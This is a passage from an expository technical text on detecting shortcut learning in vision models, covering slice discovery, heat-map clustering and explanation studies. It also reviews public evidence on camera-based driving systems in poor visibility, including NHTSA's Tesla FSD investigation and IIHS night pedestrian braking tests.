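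Such a check can't work for weather or light, which change nearly every pixel. A possible substitute is a sham edit, in which the tester asks the generator to turn a sunny image into another sunny image. Any change in the model's output then comes from the generator's side effects. If turning day into night changes a detector's output in 18 percent of images and the sham edit changes it in 7 percent, roughly 11 points can be attributed to the night itself. The subtraction is approximate because a larger edit may have larger side effects. Roder and Schweighofer swapped backgrounds for training, and a test that did the same would need a similar control, with each vehicle pasted back onto its own background.

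A sham edit reveals generators that change too much, but not those that leave the cue in place, as CoMoGAN did. The second kind is more dangerous because the model passes the test. To catch it, a tester has to name the suspected cue and measure it in both generated and real images. For the shadow under cars, the tester could compare the brightness of the strip of road below each car with the road beside it, in a few hundred generated night images and as many real ones. If the strip is much darker than its surroundings only in the generated images, a good score on them is only weak evidence that the model will work on real nights.

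## Searching a trained model for hidden dependence on conditions

Editing an image can reveal a shortcut only if someone thinks to change the feature the model relies on. Van Dijk and de Croon put shadows under a fridge and a dog because they suspected that the depth network relied on shadows. A developer with no such suspicion can search the trained model instead. Some methods look for what the model's errors have in common. Others examine which pixels or internal features its answers depend on, and could in principle find a shortcut before it causes any errors.

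### Searching combinations of listed conditions

A weak slice is a group of similar images on which a model does badly, and slice discovery is the search for such groups. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) search for weak slices defined by combinations of properties that people list in advance. The developer doesn't have to guess which combination causes trouble, but the search covers only the listed properties.

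The developer first takes the properties from the ODD and gives each one a few possible values, such as "young" and "adult" for age. A program then cuts the pedestrians out of the test images and passes the cutouts to CLIP, which picks the value whose description fits best for each property. This produces a table with one row per pedestrian, containing CLIP's labels and whether the model under test found that person. Gannamaneni and colleagues left out very small pedestrians because neither CLIP nor a human could label them reliably, and because size would otherwise have dominated the results.

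Next, a search program called SliceLine goes through the table, trying every single value and then every pair. Nine properties with two values each give 162 groups. SliceLine scores each group by

score = *α* (*e*ₛ − *e*) / *e* − (1 − *α*) (*n* − *n*ₛ) / *n*ₛ

Here *e*ₛ is the error rate in the group, *e* is the overall error rate, *n*ₛ and *n* are the numbers of pedestrians in the group and in the whole table, and *α* is 0.95. The first term raises the score of groups with high error rates, and the second lowers the score of small groups. Suppose the model misses 6 percent of 10,000 pedestrians. A group of 1,000 with an error rate of 18 percent scores 1.45. A group of 100 with an error rate of 36 percent scores −0.2, so SliceLine ranks it lower despite its higher error rate.

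### Correcting for wrong labels

CLIP's labels are often wrong, which makes weak slices look less weak than they are. Suppose a detector misses 30 percent of pedestrians in shade and 10 percent of the others. Suppose also that 70 percent of the pedestrians CLIP labels "shaded" are in shade, and 90 percent of those it labels "unshaded" are not. The miss rate is then 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24 percent for pedestrians labeled "shaded" and 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 percent for those labeled "unshaded". The detector appears to miss pedestrians in shade twice as often as others, when it misses them three times as often.

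The developer knows only the 24 and the 12 percent, but can work backward from them after checking a sample of CLIP's labels by hand. Let *a* be the error rate among objects that CLIP labels as having the property, and *b* the rate among the rest. Let *p* be the share of the "has it" labels that are correct, and *q* the share of the "lacks it" labels that are correct. Solving the two equations above for the true error rate of objects with the property gives

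true error rate = (*qa* − (1 − *p*)*b*) / (*p* + *q* − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.9 × 0.24 − 0.3 × 0.12) / 0.6 = 0.30, which is correct. If *p* + *q* is close to 1, CLIP's labels contain almost no information about the property, and the method discards the result. The method runs SliceLine once on the observed error rates and once on the corrected ones, then merges the two lists of weak slices.

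The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Bad light could easily violate this assumption, because a person who is too dark for CLIP to label correctly may also be too dark for the detector. Suppose CLIP labels 200 pedestrians "shaded" and 800 "unshaded", with the same accuracy as before, but the detector misses half of the 80 shaded pedestrians whom CLIP labeled "unshaded". The true error rate in shade is now 37 percent, while the formula gives 29 percent. Gannamaneni and colleagues derived extra terms that would account for related mistakes, but left them out because estimating them takes so much human labeling.

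Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces with existing human-made labels. The model had to recognize that each photo showed a person. It was right 94 percent of the time, and the method traced many of its errors to hats, which often made the model answer "artifact". For women in hats, the observed error rate was 38 percent, the corrected rate 61 percent and the true rate 69 percent. For beardless people in hats, the corrected rate was too high, at 69 percent compared with a true rate of 51 percent. The researchers argue that for safety it is better to overestimate an error than to underestimate it.

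### Weak slices in three pedestrian models

They then applied the method to three models that find pedestrians, each tested on a different dataset. BDD100K and Cityscapes contain street scenes, and RailSem19 contains railway scenes. The table shows two of the five weakest slices for each model.

| Dataset and model | Average error rate | Weak slice | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 5.7% | Not blurry, partly hidden | 22.1% |
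| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 5.7% | Not blurry, dark clothing | 21.0% |
| Cityscapes, SETR | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 10.5% |
| Cityscapes, SETR | 1.5% | Dark skin, dark clothing | 9.2% |
| RailSem19, Panoptic-FCN | 64.4% | Young | 86.6% |
| RailSem19, Panoptic-FCN | 64.4% | Young, dark skin | 100% |

None of these slices is defined by weather or time of day, because the search didn't include either property. It covered gender, age, skin color, clothing color, blur and size, plus whether something partly hid the person in BDD100K and whether the person was a construction worker in RailSem19. Light may still have played a part, since dark clothing is hard to see on a dark street. Gannamaneni and colleagues note that dark skin and dark clothing recur in the results for BDD100K, which has many night scenes, and Cityscapes, whose scenes are rather gray. Only 55 percent of CLIP's "dark-skinned"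 labels in Cityscapes were correct, possibly because some of the people stood in shade. If the search had included time of day, it could have tested whether dark clothing was a problem only at night.

The BDD100K results depend heavily on the correction. All five of the weakest slices consist of pedestrians who are "not blurry", although sharp pictures should be easier. CLIP's labels were correct for 48 percent of the pedestrians it labeled "not blurry" and 71 percent of those it labeled "blurry", so the correction divides by only 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19. If the detector missed 7 percent of pedestrians labeled "not blurry" and 5 percent of those labeled "blurry", the corrected error rate for sharp pedestrians would be 12.5 percent, close to the reported 12.6. But the researchers estimated CLIP's accuracy from 60 pictures per label, which leaves a standard error of about 6 points. The corrected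 rate in this example would be 10 percent if both accuracies were 6 points higher and 24 percent if both were 6 points lower.

The last row of the table has a similar problem. The researchers report an error rate of 100 percent for young, dark-skinned pedestrians in RailSem19, but they also report that this rate is 46 points above the average of 64 percent. They apparently got 110 percent from the formula and capped it at 100. An error rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the assumptions or the estimates of CLIP's accuracy were wrong for this slice. Relabeling its 173 pedestrians by hand would be a better check than a formula.

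### Searching without a list

If there is no list, a program needs another way to group images. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) used the numbers in the model's last hidden layer, which tend to be similar for similar images. Their program places a "spotlight" in the space of these numbers. An image at the center gets a weight of 1, and the weight falls to zero with distance. The program moves and resizes the spotlight to make the weighted average error as large as possible while keeping the total weight above a minimum. For image datasets, this minimum was 2 percent of the number of images. Without it, the spotlight would shrink to the single worst image. To find more groups with high error, the program discounts the errors it has already covered and searches again.

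Researchers tried this on a network that guessed people's gender from photos of faces. Five searches produced groups of faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow or partly covered, Black people in poor lighting, and Asian people. The searches used no labels for these properties, so this method can find a lighting problem without a list of conditions to check. People still had to look at the pictures and decide what each group had in common.

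*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automated that step as well. It represents each image by its CLIP embedding, a list of numbers that CLIP also computes for text. It then groups images with similar embeddings, the same correct label and the same answer from the model, so a group might contain only false alarms. To describe a group, it averages the group's embeddings, subtracts the average for the most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the result.

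The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 cases with known weak slices, drawn from photos, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created the slices by making a kind of image rare in training, giving it many wrong labels, or correlating the label with something else. Domino found the slice in 36 percent of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It did well on rare and mislabeled slices of photos. But on correlated slices, the kind that produces shortcuts, it did worse than sorting the images by correct label and model answer.

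The woodland photos suggest why. When a classifier relies only on the weather, all its misses are vehicles in sunshine and all its false alarms are empty woods under cloud. Sorting the errors into misses and false alarms therefore separates them perfectly by weather, and clustering can only make that division less accurate. Checking the two groups separately takes very little effort, so a developer should do it before trying anything more elaborate.

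Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried replacing the CLIP embeddings with activations from the model under test, which Spotlight uses. This usually worked much worse, but the gap was small for correlated slices. They suggest this is because a model that relies on a cue has to represent it internally, which makes images with that cue easier to group.

Gannamaneni and colleagues ran Domino and Spotlight on the CelebA model. Domino's weakest slice contained 64 percent of all the people the model had missed, and its suggested descriptions included "a photo of the vocalist person" but nothing about hats. Spotlight's weakest slice had an error rate of 92 percent and no description. Neither slice overlapped much with the true weak slices. However, the researchers defined the true slices using their own list of properties, which favors a method that uses that list. Spotlight and Domino may have found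 real weaknesses that the list didn't cover.

### What a weak slice proves

Even when people can describe a slice, the description is often wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave 15 computer science students groups of 20 images in which a network had often failed to detect an object such as a train or a giraffe. The groups came from Domino, from another method called PlaneSpot, or from a random selection of the network's errors. For each group, the students described the kind of image they thought the network did badly on. The researchers then tested the network on new images that fitted the description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points below the average for that object.

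Of the 136 checkable descriptions, 51 percent were correct. The figure was 73 percent for Domino, 49 percent for PlaneSpot and 35 percent for random errors. Descriptions that fitted more of the 20 images were no more likely to be correct. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot.

Johnson and colleagues think the tools mislead people because they select for errors. Suppose a detector misses 10 percent of stop signs in all weather. If 2,000 of the test photos show stop signs in snow, it will miss about 200 of those. A tool could display 20 of the misses, and anyone who saw them would conclude that snow was the problem. Measuring accuracy on a fresh sample of snowy photos would correct this mistake.

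If a slice's low accuracy persists on new images, the weakness is real, but its cause could still be image degradation, unfamiliar conditions, badly labeled images or a shortcut. Developers can then examine that slice with tests that can separate these causes, such as counterfactual edits and checking the direction of errors.

These methods can also miss a shortcut. Gannamaneni and colleagues searched only for missed pedestrians, because describing false alarms would require a list of almost everything else that can appear in a street. Their search would not reveal that a model reports nonexistent pedestrians whenever the road is wet. And if the weather matches the label in every test photo, a model that uses only the weather makes no errors, so there is no weak slice to find.

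### Clustering heat maps

Methods that examine how a model reaches its answers work even when the model makes no errors. Many produce a heat map showing how much each pixel contributed to the output. One widely used method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the model's output score and divides it among the units in the layer below in proportion to their contributions. It repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels, whose shares add up to the original score.

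Looking through thousands of heat maps by hand is impractical, so *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced SpRAy, a program that sorts them. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.) SpRAy measures how similar the heat maps are, links each one to its nearest neighbors, and divides the resulting network into clusters. Each cluster should correspond to a different way of reaching an answer. In the best-known shortcut from this work, a classifier recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photo. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted the program to larger collections by plotting the heat maps as points on a plane, where a person can see the clusters.

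Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, illustrate SpRAy with handwritten digits. Half of the zeros were red, and all the other digits were white. SpRAy separated the zeros into two clusters, one where the network used the color and one where it used the shape. In their harder tests, SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or when very few images broke the correlation. They still used it because the only other broadly suitable way they knew to sort images by shortcut was to label them by hand.

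Heat maps are particularly hard to interpret when the shortcut is lighting. Suppose a classifier adds up the brightness of all the pixels and outputs "sunny" if the total is high. Each pixel contributes its own brightness, so the heat map is a copy of the photo. A pale vehicle in the photo would stand out in the heat map, and a developer might conclude that the classifier had detected the vehicle.

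A heat map can also understate a cue that is spread over many pixels. Suppose that in a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, the overall light contributes 3 units to the score and a vehicle covering 2,500 pixels contributes 1 unit. If each contribution is divided evenly among the pixels it covers, each vehicle pixel gets almost seven times as much from the vehicle as any pixel gets from the light. The vehicle would stand out on the heat map, even though the light contributed three times as much to the score.

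Delzer and Bender point out that cues such as background texture and a color cast overlap in the image, so a person can hardly separate them on a heat map. They recommend instead clustering the contributions of units in a deeper layer, where different units may respond to different cues. This could help reveal a dependence on lighting, but a person would still have to look at the photos in each cluster to work out what they have in common.

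### Features inside ImageNet classifiers

In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched for shortcuts in a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The classifier's score for each class is a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer. For each class, the researchers split this sum into components using principal component analysis, which finds the main ways data vary. Among the hummingbird photos, for example, one component was strongest in those with a bird feeder.

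To find out what a component responds to, they started with a plain gray image and changed it step by step to make the component as strong as possible. With an ordinary network this gives meaningless noise, so they used one trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input. For the bird-feeder component, the process produced an image of a feeder with no bird. A person then looked at the ten most promising components for each class, along with the training photos in which each was strongest. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, the list contained 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

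They then tested these findings on real photos from the web that showed the cue without the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labeled photos of empty bird feeders "hummingbird". They gave the same label to some photos of bees on a feeder, although ImageNet has a class for bees. This is much stronger evidence than a heat map or a weak slice because it shows that the cue alone can produce the answer, as in Whitby's story of the tank hidden behind the dune. The test worked even though only about 15 percent of the hummingbird training photos clearly showed a feeder, and a feature this uncommon has little effect on overall accuracy.

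The same test would work for weather, since photos of cloudy woods without tanks are easy to find. But the preceding search might miss the cue. The reviewers accepted a component only if the generated image mainly showed an object that didn't belong to the class, so they would have rejected one whose image mainly showed dull light. A component that responded to overcast skies might also have produced little more than a gray image.

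### Whether explanations reveal an unsuspected shortcut

The main objection to all these explanation tools is that researchers have mostly demonstrated them on shortcuts they already knew about. In the wolf and husky study, for instance, the researchers had planted the snow themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether the tools help someone who doesn't know which shortcut to look for.

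The researchers trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, to grade X-rays of knees and to identify dog breeds. In some of the training sets, they marked one class with a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the mark to other images made it choose the marked class more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10 percent of the time. They then compared the explanations for the faulty and sound networks.

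When the researchers knew about the tag and used images that contained it, the heat maps of faulty networks highlighted it, but those of sound networks often did too. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told from that whether the network was faulty. For dog breeds, the researchers scored each heat map by its similarity to an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. Depending on the technique, the average score was 0.71 to 0.88 for faulty networks and 0.73 to 0.81 for sound ones. None of the heat-map techniques reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

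In a separate experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants, but not others, about possible spurious signals. Participants saw a heat map, scores for how much the network relied on several named concepts, the training images that had most influenced the answer, or no explanation. The table shows the median ratings.

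| Explanation | No warning, sound network | No warning, faulty network | Warning, sound network | Warning, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had received a warning and saw concept scores rejected the faulty network. Concept scores require someone to name the concept in advance, so they can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the tools are ineffective for unknown shortcuts. The tools did slightly better than that, since people without a warning rated the faulty network a point lower than the sound one when they saw heat maps or concept scores. But they still gave the faulty network a 3, which is neutral, and few developers would withdraw a model because of a neutral rating.

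Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain the necessary information even if people can't see it. They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks for each of three planted cues (a small square, a stripe, and noise added to every pixel). They used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train a classifier to tell faulty networks from sound ones, then tested it on the other 30 of each kind, where guessing would be right half the time.

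With heat maps of simple flat shapes, the classifier was right 80 percent of the time for the square, 83 percent for the stripe and 72 percent for the noise. With images of three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98 percent of the time for all three cues. It succeeded on the three-dimensional shapes even when the images didn't contain the cue, came from classes unrelated to it and had heat maps that looked normal to people.

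This result is evidence against the claim that heat maps contain no sign of an unknown shortcut, but it doesn't give developers a way to find one. The researchers trained the classifier on 140 networks in which they had planted faults, and the test networks had the same planted cue. To use this approach for weather, developers would have to train many networks that rely on the weather and many that don't, so they would already have to suspect the weather. The images were also much simpler than street scenes. Neither group planted a change of light, but the noise and the blurred background, like a change of light, spread over large parts of the image. The blur was the hardest cue for Adebayo and colleagues to detect, and with flat shapes the noise was the hardest for Cardozo and colleagues to detect from heat maps.

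## Evidence from vehicles in use

Carmakers rarely let outsiders examine the networks in their cars. The public evidence on vehicles already on the road consists mostly of crash reports, drivers' complaints and track tests. These can show that a system fails in certain light or weather, but they seldom show why.

The most detailed public record concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. FSD uses only cameras to detect the road ahead. Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has been investigating how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

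### FSD in glare, fog and dust

*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists the four crashes that prompted the agency's investigation. In each, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged crashed after entering an area of poor visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. The case then covered about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death and one injury, and NHTSA planned to examine six more recent incidents. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also narrowed the alleged defect from a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, as it was described in 2024, to a failure of the "degradation detection system", the software that should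 detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

Thick fog impairs every camera, but a car that detects the problem can slow down or hand over to the driver in time. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

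Tesla introduced the degradation detection system when it began to abandon radar in mid-2021. The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla filed the required report on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. Almost two years later, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. The effect could have ranged from a slightly earlier warning to no crash at all. The update apparently would not have changed the other six crashes.

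There may have been more than nine such crashes. Tesla described limits in its data and labeling that prevented it from identifying them consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The missing crashes may also differ from the known ones. A company that finds low-visibility crashes by searching for cars that logged poor visibility will miss those in which the detection system did not detect it, which are the most relevant here. When NHTSA requested more crash records in July 2026, it avoided this problem by including crashes where an analyst or a driver identified the poor visibility afterward.

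That letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), also defines reduced visibility as circumstances, such as dust or a bright light, that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Darkness that headlights overcome and rain that wipers remove may not count. The case therefore covers crashes that involve degradation. The definition would exclude a crash in which FSD missed a well-lit pedestrian because its training images had linked darkness with empty roads. NHTSA's findings document degradation and a failure to notice it, but they do not establish that FSD had learned a shortcut, and NHTSA does not allege one.

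### What NHTSA asked for

In one of the letter's 24 requests, NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect an object, and the greatest at which it can classify one, in clear conditions and in fog, smoke and glare. A car traveling at speed *v* needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, where *t* is the reaction time and *a* is the braking deceleration. At 30 meters per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needs 109 meters, so a warning in the last second would come much too late. If the system could detect a stopped car from 150 meters away in clear air but only 50 meters away in fog, it would have to slow to about 65 km/h in fog to be able to stop in time.

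NHTSA also asked Tesla to state, where it could, the fog density or visibility range for these detection distances. This would help show whether the fog was hiding objects or detection was failing for another reason. If fog only hides objects, detection distance should shrink roughly in step with visibility. A sharp drop in thin haze, when a person could still easily see the car ahead, would need another explanation, such as the system's unfamiliarity with haze or its reliance on a shortcut.

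Tesla was also asked which conditions the system recognizes and drives through, which make it hand control to the driver, and which it cannot recognize. Tesla can't identify the unrecognized conditions from the system's own logs, because they would leave no entry. It would need an independent record, such as weather reports or people's judgments of the video.

NHTSA's questions about training data come closest to a dataset audit. They concern two versions of the software that detects impaired cameras, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each version, NHTSA asks for the size of the training, validation and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the number of correct and incorrect outputs, and ten random examples of each condition that triggers the software.

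This detector could also rely on a shortcut. If most of its examples of poor visibility were dull and gray, it might learn to use dimness as the sign of poor visibility and then miss sunlit dust, which is bright. The totals for fog, glare and dust would not reveal this, so NHTSA would also need to know how those examples were distributed by brightness, time of day and place.

NHTSA also asked how Tesla had reduced false braking in poor visibility and what it had given up to do so. Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real cases, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the cameras are impaired in 100 of 10,000 moments of driving. A sensitive detector catches 90 of these and raises 198 false alarms, so only 31 percent of its alarms are real. With a stricter threshold, it might catch 60 and raise 20 false alarms. Three-quarters of its alarms would then be real, but it would miss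 40 impaired moments instead of 10.

In 2024 Tesla also made its "FSD Degraded" alert less conspicuous by changing it from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA asked why, and whether Tesla had tested how the change affected drivers' ability to respond.

### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that adding ordinary radar makes a car less safe because it adds more noise than information. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk made this case but conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He objected that no such radar existed, which Electrek's writer disputes.

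On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also described a "direct photon-counting" capability that, in NHTSA's summary, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has since asked for the tests behind this claim and a list of the cars that have the capability. It also asked Tesla whether several public statements were accurate, including a post by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that FSD could operate in all conditions. He was replying to a post whose video said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

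During the first phase of the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA now wants the messages, tests and data behind it. Electrek, guessing from the title, thinks the document almost certainly shows that radar detects things that cameras miss. Even if Electrek is right, the document would be evidence that Tesla knew about degradation, not evidence of what its networks had learned.

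Tesla's answers may never become public. In 2025 it requested confidentiality for the whole text of one response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla sought the same protection for data on 22 reported incidents, arguing that the data would show competitors how its software works and how it investigates incidents.

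Tesla's answers to the July 2026 letter were due on August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 requests, including those about photon counting, the radar document, the individual crashes and false braking. The case still appeared to be open on December 5, 2026, when *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) discussed it without mentioning a recall or closure. That article is AI-generated and therefore weak evidence, but the timing is plausible. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027. The AI-generated article also reports that version 15 of FSD, which Tesla began releasing in November, controls speed better in bad weather.

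### Pedestrians in reflective strips

Track tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, are better suited to finding a false cue because the researchers could change one thing at a time. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h toward an adult mannequin on a crosswalk at night and measured how much each car's automatic emergency braking reduced its speed before impact.

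The crosswalk was unlit or had street lighting of 10 or 20 lux. US highway officials recommend 20 lux. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips 3 centimeters wide on its limbs and joints. Strips in those places help human drivers recognize a walking person by the way the joints move.

The table shows the average speed reduction for the Mazda CX-5 with low-beam headlights. A car that stopped in time would score 100 percent.

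| Mannequin's clothing | Unlit | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| White | about 34% | about 34% | about 34% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the brighter street lighting, the Mazda lost most of its speed before reaching a mannequin in black. With strips added to the black clothes, the car didn't slow down at all. The Honda CR-V slowed for black clothing and for white clothing when the crosswalk was lit, but never for the strips or the jacket. The Subaru Forester avoided the mannequin in all of its 53 trials except one with the strips.

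Darkness by itself explains some of the failures. On the unlit crosswalk, switching from low to high beams raised the speed reduction for a mannequin in black from 30 to 68 percent in the Mazda and from 0 to 40 percent in the Honda. But darkness can't explain why the cars did worse when the mannequin reflected more light.

Kidd and Spivey don't know why the strips had this effect. They suggest that the systems may have detected separate segments instead of a complete human form. The cause could also be degradation, if the bright strips made the camera reduce its exposure until the black clothes disappeared. Or the systems may have learned a shortcut. At night, most small, bright reflective patches are on signs, posts and traffic cones, so a network could learn to treat them as evidence that an object is not a person.

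To narrow this down, the researchers could also hang the strips on a stand next to a mannequin in plain black. The body's outline would then be unbroken, so if the Mazda still failed to brake, Kidd and Spivey's explanation would be unlikely. If the camera's images showed no change in exposure, and the system had labeled the mannequin as a post or a cone, a shortcut would be the most likely explanation.

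Each figure in the table comes from at most three trials for each direction in which the mannequin crossed, which may explain the odd results for white clothing. The finding about the strips is more reliable, because neither the Mazda nor the Honda responded to them at any light level. Adding radar does not fully solve the problem. Two of the three cars had it, so at least one of the two that did not respond to the strips had it.

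The researchers tested only three car models, using a mannequin. They warn that standard mannequins may encourage carmakers to design systems too narrowly around the mannequins' appearance, and recommend that testers vary the clothing. An earlier study they cite found that pedestrian braking reduced police-reported pedestrian crashes on real roads by 27 percent, but found no benefit on unlit roads at night. The missing benefit on unlit roads, like the lower night scores of detectors in driving datasets, could have several causes.

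### Braking for shadows

A car that brakes for no apparent reason may be responding to a false cue, and drivers often blame shadows or overpasses for this "phantom braking". NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 complaints (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). It closed the case on June 29, 2026, having counted about 25,900 incidents and no crashes among 695,000 cars (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026).

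Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) gives NHTSA's reasons for closing the probe. NHTSA considered the hazard low, partly because the cars stayed in their lanes and didn't slow enough for following vehicles to hit them. Incident reports had also fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, and Tesla had released software updates in early 2022 to address the problem. None of these reasons concerns what the cars had braked for.

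In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11479806*, a driver alleges about 75 emergency braking events on a 4,500-mile trip, or about one every 60 miles, with no visible cause. The driver in VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11457020* alleges sudden braking on flat roads in clear weather. Both accounts may be accurate, but a person looking at an empty road can't tell whether the car reacted to a shadow, a dip in the road or a map error.

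The drop in reports doesn't show that Tesla removed a false cue, because the company could also have reduced reports by requiring the system to be more certain before it braked.

Tesla could test the shadow explanation if its records include times and places, because an overpass casts a shadow only in sunshine. If cars braked at the same overpass about equally often in sunshine, under cloud and at night, the structure or the map would be the more likely cause. If they braked mainly in sunshine, and at a point that moved with the shadow during the day, the shadow would be the more likely cause. Tesla supplied 25,731 of the incidents in NHTSA's count, which might well be enough for this comparison.

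### Counting crashes without knowing the miles

A count of crashes in fog means little without the number of miles driven in fog. In a hypothetical case, FSD has 100 crashes, nine of them in poor visibility. Those figures can't show whether crashes are more likely in poor visibility unless we also know how much of the driving took place in it.

| Share of FSD miles in poor visibility | Crash rate per mile, compared with good visibility |
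|---|---|
| 9% | the same |
| 3% | 3.2 times as high |
| 1% | 9.8 times as high |

NHTSA asked Tesla for its cars' monthly mileage by model and driving mode, such as FSD or manual driving, but not by weather or light. NHTSA will be able to use these figures to track FSD's overall crash rate over time, but not to compare its crash rates in fog and in clear air. Tesla might be able to estimate mileage by weather by matching its cars' locations with weather records. Mileage in glare would be harder to estimate because glare depends on both the road's direction and the sun's position.

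Even a rate almost ten times as high would not show that FSD was worse than a person, because people also crash more in fog. A fair comparison needs manual driving on the same roads in the same weather, and has to account for when drivers switch FSD off. If many do so when fog gets thick, FSD's remaining miles in fog will be the easier ones, and it will seem safer than it is. Drivers may also take over just before a crash. NHTSA's definition deals with this by including any crash in which FSD was engaged at some point in the previous 15 seconds.

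Nine crashes is a small sample, even apart from the uncertainty about mileage. If crashes happen independently, a count of nine is compatible with a long-run average of about four to 17 over the same driving. Adding the six incidents NHTSA is still examining would raise the total by two-thirds.

Publicity also affects complaint counts. Complaints about phantom braking rose from 354 in February 2022 to 758 by May 4, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla. News of the investigation probably prompted more owners to complain, since the cars are unlikely to have become twice as bad in 11 weeks. Most incidents never reach the regulator through complaints from the public. NHTSA's final count includes 1,182 such complaints, less than 5 percent of the incidents.

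Carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but the public versions often omit the details most useful for finding the cause. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. A false cue, a hardware fault or a driver who didn't respond to warnings could make a car stop like that, but Tesla redacted the reasons. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same problem with redacted records of three further crashes.

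### Data that could reveal a shortcut

To find out whether a car had relied on the light or weather, investigators would need video of each failure and a person's judgment of whether the missed object was clearly visible. NHTSA has asked for video of the nine crashes and any others that fit its definition. Investigators would also need recordings of uneventful drives, because crash videos alone can't show how often the system worked in the same conditions.

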